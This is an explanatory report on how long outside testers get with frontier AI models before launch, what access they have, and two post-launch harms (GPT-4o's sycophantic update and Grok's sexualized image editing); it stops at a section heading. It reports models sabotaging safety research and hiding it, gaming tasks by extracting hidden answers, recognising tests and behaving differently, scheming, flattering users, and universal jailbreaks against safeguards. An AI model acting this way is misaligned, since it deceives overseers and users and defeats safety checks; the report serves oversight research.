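# The gap between frontier AI model launches and independent safety testing

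## How a frontier model is tested and released

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A new model can often do things its predecessor could not, and some of these are dangerous if misused, such as finding security holes in widely used software or helping with work on pathogens. Before launch, when the model becomes available to the general public, the developer tests it and often lets people or organizations outside the company test it too. These outside testers usually get days or a few weeks. Much of what they and others learn about a model's safety comes out after launch, and people disagree about whether the law should require a minimum wait before launch.

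### From finished training to public use

During training, developers save checkpoints (versions of the model at particular moments) and keep variants for different purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. A system card is the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. They consist of refusals that the developer trains into the model, classifiers (smaller models that flag or block dangerous text) and monitoring of user accounts.

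OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) sets out the steps for three models, Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. OpenAI measured their abilities against thresholds in its own risk policy. In cybersecurity, a model rates High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It rates Critical if, for example, it can find and build working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help. To check whether Sol reached Critical, OpenAI set it to work for days on widely used software, including browsers. Sol found credible memory flaws and developed some of them part of the way into attacks, but it never completed one, and OpenAI rated it High.

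OpenAI then built several layers of safeguards. It trained the models to refuse harmful requests. While Sol or Terra writes an answer, a classifier checks the model's internal activity and can pause the text until a second check clears it. A two-stage monitor scans every conversation, and OpenAI reviews accounts that cross a risk threshold and sometimes bans them. Vetted security and biology professionals can apply for looser restrictions.

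OpenAI also tested its own safeguards with over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. Under the best jailbreak from this search, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after further fixes.

Outside testing overlapped with all this. Four private red-team organizations, whose staff act as attackers, got access on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI changed the safeguards as their reports came in. A limited preview followed, and OpenAI wrote at the time that testing would continue during it. By July 9 the models were broadly available. This is a staged release, in which selected users get a model before everyone else, and the stages can be close together. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model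 aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organizations got GPT-6 Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

Models and their documentation keep changing after launch. In August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 under the same safeguards. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments were one-off snapshots and companies frequently updated their systems without giving third parties access to reassess them.

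### Who the outside testers are

Two government institutes play a leading part in testing before launch, both by agreement with the developers. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. The other is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. UK AISI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking skill, whether it would sabotage safety research, how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving, and how strong its safeguards were.

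Private groups tend to specialize. METR measures how long and complex a task a model can finish on its own, to help judge whether people could lose control of such systems. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning strategic deception by a model. The non-profit SecureBio tests whether models can help with biological weapons, and Irregular, a security company, tests their hacking ability. Developers also hire red-teamers on contract. Anthropic reports that one such firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours on Claude Fable 5.1 and sent it over 6,500 requests.

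These testers may not be fully independent. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. METR accepts access and free usage but no payment. It published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. It also cautions against treating the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

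At launch, academics, independent security researchers and ordinary users can begin testing the model too. There are many of them, and they use it in ways that no test plan foresees. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators never get more than this public access. A single organization may work both before and after launch. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, twelve of which came from partnerships with developers. METR produced the other three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement.

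### What each kind of access allows

Through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), a tester can send prompts and read answers. This is enough to try jailbreaks and see what users will see, but it is a poor way to find out what the model could do at its most dangerous. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: the public version's guardrails hide the model's full capabilities, limits on the number of requests can rule out statistically meaningful results, and no amount of sampling can cover every possible prompt.

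Testers can avoid the first obstacle by using a version without safeguards. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and a variant without biological content filters, which OpenAI calls "railfree". The railfree variant scored 85% on a test of whether it could reproduce biological AI models from published papers, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some actors, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that the model's judgment had important limits.

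Testers may also see the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before and between its answers. This helps them tell a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), having an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and turned up many cases of cheating.

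UK AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where sabotage of safety research was already under way, and the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage in its chain of thought but did not mention it to the user. A tester with only a chat window would have had to infer the sabotage from the model's work.

The deepest form of access, to a model's internals, lets a tester inspect or alter the activity inside the network and retrain the model to draw out hidden abilities. This can reveal behavior that prompting misses. It also carries the greatest risk of leaking trade secrets or the model itself. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had used this kind of full access to test a closed commercial model.

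Access that falls between a chat window and full access is often called "grey-box", but definitions vary. Charnock and colleagues put chain-of-thought access in the most basic category, "black-box", while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. OpenAI uses "grey box" for what it gave UK AISI's safeguard testers: the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the monitor that reads conversations, and live feedback on which messages the classifiers flagged. Real attackers would have none of these, so a jailbreak that took the institute hours might take someone else longer.

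### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

Outside tests produce two kinds of findings. Capability findings describe what the model can do when nothing restricts it. Safeguard or behavior findings describe failures, in which the protections let something through or the model itself acts badly.

Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model behind different safeguards, so their results show the difference between testing capabilities and testing safeguards. Anthropic's own staff tested the capabilities of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. It turned known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, in a test setup without some of the browser's usual defenses. Fable 5.1, the public configuration, usually hands flagged hacking requests to an older model. Trajectory Labs, working on a different set of tasks, got no complete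 exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. This is evidence that the safeguards work, but the underlying model can still write exploits, and anyone who bypassed the safeguards could use that ability.

Capability tests mostly err by missing things a model can do, so developers push the model hard. OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and its safety tests at the lowest setting, which accounts for most everyday use. Even so, capability results can be unreliable. METR mainly measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got about 11.3 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered neither figure robust. The cheating included extracting hidden source code that gave away an answer. This finding about the model's behavior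 was arguably more useful than the time estimates.

Safeguard tests have the opposite weakness, since testers prove a lot if they break in even once but little if they fail. OpenAI says that all the problems the four private red-team organizations found in GPT-5.6 were fixed before launch. In the same period, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and these appeared not to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Both accounts can be true, because a company can fix every flaw that testers report and still launch a model that has others.

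A capability result should still apply to the launched model as long as its parameters have barely changed, but a safeguard result can become outdated overnight. A developer can retrain a classifier or rewrite a policy without touching the model, which is also why a jailbreak can often be patched quickly. A dangerous ability usually takes longer to fix, and a developer who learns of one shortly before launch can restrict access, add safeguards, delay the launch or return the model to training.

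### Access window and post-launch gap

The access window is the time between an outside tester's first access to a model and the model's launch. The post-launch gap is the time between launch and the first published independent finding about the model's safety. The example below shows both intervals for an invented model with one outside tester.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2 | The tester gets access to checkpoint A |
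| March 2–6 | The tester adapts its software to the new model |
| March 9–13 | Five days of tests on checkpoint A |
| March 16–20 | The developer withdraws A and trains the model further |
| March 23–25 | Three days of tests on checkpoint B |
| March 26–27 | The tester writes a confidential report for the developer |
| March 30 | The developer retrains its classifiers and opens a limited preview to twenty companies |
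| April 1 | Launch |
| April 15 | A university team publishes a jailbreak |

The access window is 30 days, from March 2 to April 1. The preview does not end it, because the general public still has no access. The post-launch gap is 14 days. The tester ran tests on only eight days of the window, five of them on a checkpoint that the developer later changed. Nobody outside the developer tested the classifiers that went live on April 1. If checkpoint B is the model that launched, the tester's capability results still apply, but its safeguard results do not, because the safeguards have since changed.

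METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and ran a small number of tests. It based its assessment mainly on other material, including scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They also see a drawback to a longer window, because over 20 business days a model may change so much that the tested version is too different from the one that launches.

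The post-launch gap also needs careful interpretation because it ends with the first published independent finding, however narrow. A report on autonomous software work ends it even if nobody outside the developer has published anything about the biological safeguards. The gap is zero when a tester publishes by launch day, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

UK AISI found a problem with the safeguards of GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own red-teaming confirmed the fix, but in the last days before launch the institute could not run proper tests on the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

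## How many days outside testers got before launch, 2024 to 2026

Outside testers had a week or two with most frontier models launched between 2024 and 2026 whose testing times are public. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while METR got its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before launch. Developers and testers publish these figures piecemeal in system cards and reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists many of them. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, which miclchen spot-checked and corrected. miclchen advises readers who need verified figures to consult the original sources.

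Some of the entries match other documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also puts METR's work on GPT-5 at three weeks, and METR's published log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, has the same dates as the list. Charnock and colleagues also report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the other rows below are based on miclchen's quotations from system cards and testers' reports. The last two rows come from later publications.

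| Model | Launch | Outside tester | First access to launch | Reported time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | Unnamed groups | Not public | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Not public |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Not public | Mostly one week |
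| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Not public | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Not public | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | METR | 15 days | 10 days to a draft report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days |
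| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | CAISI | Not public | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | Not public | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | CAISI | Not public | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Not public, but shorter |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Not public | 8 days |
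| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 9, 2026 | Four private red-team organizations | Up to 36 days | Not public |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | METR | Not public | 10 business days |

The fourth column gives the access window, and the figure in the fifth is usually shorter. For example, METR got access to o1-preview on September 3, 2024 and stopped testing on September 9, three days before launch. The fifth column mixes two measures because some testers report how long they had access and others report how long they worked. The two figures for o3 would match if OpenAI counted working days.

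Outside groups can also get different amounts of time before the same launch, so anyone who quotes one figure has to say which group it covers. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5, while two other groups spent two weeks attacking the connections between ChatGPT and outside services such as email. Nineteen biologists looked for jailbreaks over 10 days, and the research group FAR.AI did 80 hours of red-teaming in one week.

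### The windows that nobody publishes

Nearly all the rows concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's one row has no tester names or dates, and miclchen found no figures for xAI or Meta. These gaps don't mean that the other companies kept all outside testers out. METR evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, and says xAI has given it access and free usage.

Reporting is incomplete even for companies that do disclose how long testers had. METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but its list of reports gives publication dates and no access dates. METR described in detail which versions of GPT-5.6 Sol it received, but not when it received them. Some of this information is missing because of METR's confidentiality policy. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved in evaluating an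 unreleased model may know the evaluation's timeline or which developer built the model, and they discuss it by codename.

The table therefore includes only disclosed testing windows, and it is hard to tell whether these are longer or shorter than usual. Their average would be a poor guide to the industry as a whole. Developers have a reason to disclose long windows, which look responsible, while testers have a reason to disclose short ones, to warn readers not to rely too heavily on the results. METR's remark that it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week seems to be such a warning.

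### GPT-5: what METR could conclude in four weeks

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1, six days before launch. It evaluated gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. METR tested whether the model might speed up AI research more than tenfold, mislead its developers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or get and keep the computers and money it needs to run without human control, known as "rogue replication".

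METR relied mainly on its usual measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. The result fitted the long-term trend, and METR judged it far too low for any of the three dangers. To check that the tests still included tasks too hard for GPT-5, METR identified at least seven that the model never completed and for which METR was confident that the failures were real.

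A low score is reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. But METR staff who read some of the reasoning themselves found that GPT-5 sometimes identified that it was being tested and adjusted its approach to suit. In one run, it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

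METR also asked OpenAI a list of questions that no outsider could settle by prompting the model. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide its reasoning, and knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR said these answers gave it much more confidence than it had had in earlier pre-launch evaluations, though it was relying on OpenAI's word. When METR received similar answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, it stated that it had not verified them and was assuming they were true.

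METR tentatively concluded that all three dangers were unlikely. It added that this would probably remain so for somewhat stronger models, up to an improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. This margin was important because METR saw a problem with the timing of its own evaluation. A model that can sabotage research or escape control is dangerous as soon as the company's staff start using it, and a thief could steal it before launch. If METR had found a serious danger of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed when it got access. Extra weeks before launch would have helped only if they had come before OpenAI began using the model internally. METR therefore wants such assessments to happen before or during training, or to leave enough margin to cover the next model too.

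The log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a shorter testing window can shrink further. METR got an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI said the second checkpoint was final. On November 12, it said a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. Everything in the published report dates from after the bug notice, except some results on the early checkpoint.

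The evaluation was still useful, because METR only needed to show that the new model was a modest step beyond GPT-5, which it had already studied. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, again in line with the trend. But METR did not assess sabotage inside the company, which it had covered for GPT-5. It wrote that a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

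### Claude Opus 4.6: why Apollo gave no assessment

Apollo Research got one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26. Anthropic launched the model on February 5. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo decided against a formal assessment "at this stage" because it expected that developing the further experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time".

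Apollo already had a large set of tests for scheming. The most likely reason it needed new ones is that models increasingly recognize tests. If a model behaves well because it knows someone is checking, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it will act in real use.

Apollo had this problem with GPT-5. In 26 evaluations, the model acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. But GPT-5 often reasoned about what a typical test looks like or what the grader was looking for. It did so less often in the runs where it took covert action, which suggests that its behavior depended partly on whether it took the situation for a test. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5 sometimes schemed even after considering that it might be in a test. Still, Apollo said it had become harder to distinguish a model with no tendency to deceive from one that avoids deception to pass the test.

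With GPT-5, Apollo could read the model's suspicions in its chain of thought. This was harder with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model did better than its predecessor on a measure of how often it talks about being tested, but further analysis inside and outside the company suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Testers can set aside runs in which a model voices suspicion, but they have no simple way to find runs in which it suspects a test and doesn't say so.

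The system card describes a possible way around this. Anthropic repeated some of its behavior tests while suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of closed models were not known to have. So Apollo may have needed deeper access as well as more time.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They also studied how well the models could tell such simulations from real deployment, and how inclined the models were to try.

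Anthropic's own tests did not settle all the questions the missing assessment left open. The company had been using benchmark cutoffs to rule out that a model could do a junior researcher's job, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic based its decision mainly on staff impressions and a survey in which none of the 16 participants thought the model could fully replace such a researcher. It also promised a separate report on sabotage risk, which it published on February 10, five days after launch. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and published its review on March 12, five weeks after launch.

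### The private terms behind access

The testers in the table had no legal right to access the models. Each got access because a developer agreed to give it, usually under a one-off contract. Brundage and colleagues found that regulators and the public rarely see the terms of these contracts, and that the developer has substantial influence over when a test happens, what it covers and what the tester may publish. Anthropic described its arrangement for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch as "fairly short notice".

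METR is unusually open about its terms. OpenAI had the same right to review METR's text and block parts of it for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for trade secrets and not interfere with its judgments about risk. It could also publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the public version of the GPT-5 report omitted details of the questions to OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the August 1 results. Sato added that none of these omissions affected the report's conclusions or tone. Readers cannot check this, but it counts in METR's favor that it listed the cuts.

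These terms are better than the earliest ones. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its first work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluators got. The pilot examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, so it did not depend on a launch date. METR ran a similar exercise from August to October 2026.

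Unlike METR, the 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 worked under paid contracts with OpenAI. Testers who depend on such contracts for income have a reason not to annoy the client. Brundage and colleagues want testers to disclose their financial ties and contracts to have standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

An outside tester that objects has few options, and none of them delays a launch. It can state its reservations in its report, as METR does, if the developer's review leaves them in. It can refuse to give an assessment, as Apollo did, or wait and test the public version without the company's help. Apollo's refusal became public because Anthropic reported it, but a developer could leave an unfinished assessment out of its system card, and outsiders might never learn that it had begun.

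### Access levels and the 20-day standard

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that a developer can say in a word or two what its testers got. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers, chain of thought, several checkpoints, a version without refusals, filters on or off | Retraining on the tester's own data, probabilities of each word, the safety classifiers' responses | Full view of the network's internal activity, freer retraining, direct access to the classifiers |
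| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, short statements about internal tests, a description of the safeguards | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Contents of the training data, full internal reports, datasets used for safety training |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step changes, or launches that depend on the test results |

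The levels are meant to match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign. Charnock and colleagues equate level 1 with "best practice", level 2 with the state of the art and level 3 with more innovative methods. They think the companies can reach level 2 today.

The 20 business days come from the code, which calls this period appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It says testers should have enough technical access to examine the properties they are assessing and, where relevant, should see system prompts, training details, the developer's own results and known weaknesses. It is more tentative than the code about time, saying that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" when a system is "substantially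 novel". A minor update like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might therefore need less time under AEF-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues would ask for 20 days even at level 1.

METR got access to GPT-5 28 days before launch, a period with exactly 20 working days, which meets the 20-working-day standard. Its evaluation took three weeks, or about 15 working days. METR had 10 working days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the standard. UK AISI had five working days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before launch, a quarter of the standard, and three with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15%. The private red-teamers of GPT-5.6 Sol had more than 20 working days if the count runs to July 9, 2026.

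In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. GPT-4o may be an exception, since its red-teaming began about ten weeks before launch, but nobody has published how long any one tester had. Most of the windows in the table are too short for even the lowest level, so companies generally fall short of the "best practice" on testing time that the code asks for.

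### What longer access should add

Charnock and colleagues expect longer windows to reveal more hidden abilities and weaknesses and to correct false alarms, because testers could debug their software and repeat each test often enough to rule out luck. They assume that the testing team stays the same size, so more days mean more hours of expert work. Doubling the window would help little if the tester also halved its staff.

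The number of days testers need also depends on their depth of access. Retraining a model or studying its internals takes longer than prompting it, so deeper access usually calls for more days. A tester with only a few days can't make much use of hundreds of pages of internal documents. But a tester who can see the probability of each word needs fewer samples to get a stable result, which partly makes up for a short window. Longer windows take more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

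No published study appears to have measured how much more testers find with each additional week. Charnock and colleagues base their argument on how evaluations work and on testers' complaints about short deadlines. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer that greater access had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones, but she also credited better testing methods. METR got more time, more information and a view of the model's reasoning at the same time, so its experience can't show how much the extra time alone helped.

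The GPT-5 results suggest that the value of extra testing time depends on the question. The 19 biologists reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that only three contained information of practical use for bioweapons and said its monitor would have blocked those. The two groups that attacked ChatGPT's connections reported 47 findings in two weeks. Ten were notable, and OpenAI improved its defenses before launch. In a week or two, this kind of testing can produce results that a developer can act on.

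Questions about a model's intentions take longer to answer. Apollo judged that it could not build the experiments it wanted for Opus 4.6 in the time available, and nobody knows whether 20 business days would have been enough. For some of these questions, access may be a bigger obstacle than time. METR worries that future models could appear better behaved only because they have learned to evade monitoring. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, it said that ordinary testing before launch could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

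Developers and testers could measure how testing time affects findings with fairly little effort. If testers recorded the day on which they made each finding, others could see whether discoveries slow down after a week. A stricter study would compare reports from two similar teams that tested the same checkpoint, one for a week and the other for four.

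## Harm that users found first: the GPT-4o update and Grok's image editing

When a developer updates a model after launch or adds a feature, ordinary users may be the first outsiders to try the change. This seems to have happened in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad decisions. It seems to have happened again with image editing in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025 and January 2026, people on Musk's social network X used Grok to turn photos of women and children into sexualized images.

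### The GPT-4o update, April 24 to 29, 2025

GPT-4o had been public for almost a year when OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24. The rollout finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce it. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

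OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day.

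The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

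Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally showed good results. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. This test was badly suited to finding sycophancy because it measured user approval, which the training had also rewarded. OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No pre-deployment test tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some of OpenAI's own expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favorable test results over their impressions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

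After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and the A/B results look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and describe known limitations when announcing small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. None of these commitments gave outside safety testers a role.

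*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the problem, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. GPT-4o was the default model, and the update was at full strength for roughly three days, from Friday until the new system prompt late on Sunday. The number of people who encountered it was probably between about 214 million, if each person used ChatGPT on only one day a week and use was spread evenly, and close to 500 million, if everyone used it daily. Most of them probably got nothing worse than undeserved praise, and it is not known how many acted on bad advice.

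### Grok's image editing, December 2025 and January 2026

In late December 2025, X users began flooding Grok's account with requests to alter photos of real women and children, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). They asked Grok to undress the people in the photos, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Grok posted the results where anyone on X could see them.

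On December 31, the AI-detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute in the stream of Grok images it observed, as Indicator reported. On January 5, the research group AI Forensics published a larger analysis, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, which covered 20,000 Grok images collected from December 25 to January 1. Of these, 53% contained people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people presented as women. Google's Gemini model classified about 2% of all the images as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

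On January 22, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 9, some 23,000 of them of children. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It used AI to help classify them. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling these counts up to all 4.6 million images gives the two estimates.

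For a random sample of this size, the overall share of 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images. The estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images, and its 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for classification errors, which could matter more. If the AI wrongly flagged one in a thousand sampled images as showing a sexualized child, 20 of the 101 would be errors.

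The New York Times separately estimated that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. This total is lower than CCDH's partly because CCDH also counted men and children. The 41% share is close to AI Forensics' results, in which women in minimal attire made up about 43% of images (81% of 53%).

Copyleaks' early estimate was enough to show that the safeguards were failing, but it was much too low as a guide to the scale of the harm. Copyleaks estimated one sexualized image a minute, while CCDH's estimate works out at 190. Copyleaks had called its estimate conservative and counted only what it observed, and use of the tool may also have grown after December 31.

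The number of people depicted is harder to estimate, since users could alter the same person's photos many times and some images may show invented people. If each real person appeared in 10 to 100 of the 3 million images, between 30,000 and 300,000 people were affected. This is a rough guess, and it leaves out people who only saw the images.

### Restrictions and regulators

On January 9, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool and made them easier to identify, but subscribers could still make the images. Five days later, on January 14, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This restriction applied to all users, including subscribers. According to DW, X also blocked the generation of such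 images in places where they are illegal.

These measures were incomplete. On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the block on editing was not yet working. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app could still undress people in images, and that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on January 15.

Regulators were involved before X's second round of restrictions. NPR reported on January 12 that X was facing bans and investigations, according to a risk assessment of Grok by Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14, the day X announced the wider restrictions. The timing suggests that official pressure contributed, although public outrage was also growing. Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked AlgorithmWatch's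 research into nonconsensual sexual images, and called on the European Commission to do more to secure researchers' access to evidence.

The table counts days from the start of each release. It gives Grok's start as a range because AI Forensics' data begin on December 25 and CCDH's on December 29.

| | GPT-4o update | Grok image editing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | April 24, 2025 | December 25–29, 2025 |
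| First public evidence | By day 3 | Almost at once |
| First outside measurement | Unclear | Day 2–6 (Copyleaks); day 7–11 (AI Forensics) |
| First restriction | Day 3: new system prompt | Day 11–15: paying users only |
| Broader fix | Day 5: rollback complete | Day 16–20: block on undressing real people, with gaps |
| Estimated reach | 200–500 million users | About 3 million images, perhaps of 30,000–300,000 people |

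OpenAI's fix was easier than xAI's because it could switch back to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback also left outsiders only about five days to measure the fault while the update was live. xAI could have turned image editing off altogether while it built better safeguards, but it kept the feature running for subscribers.

### Would outside testers have caught these faults?

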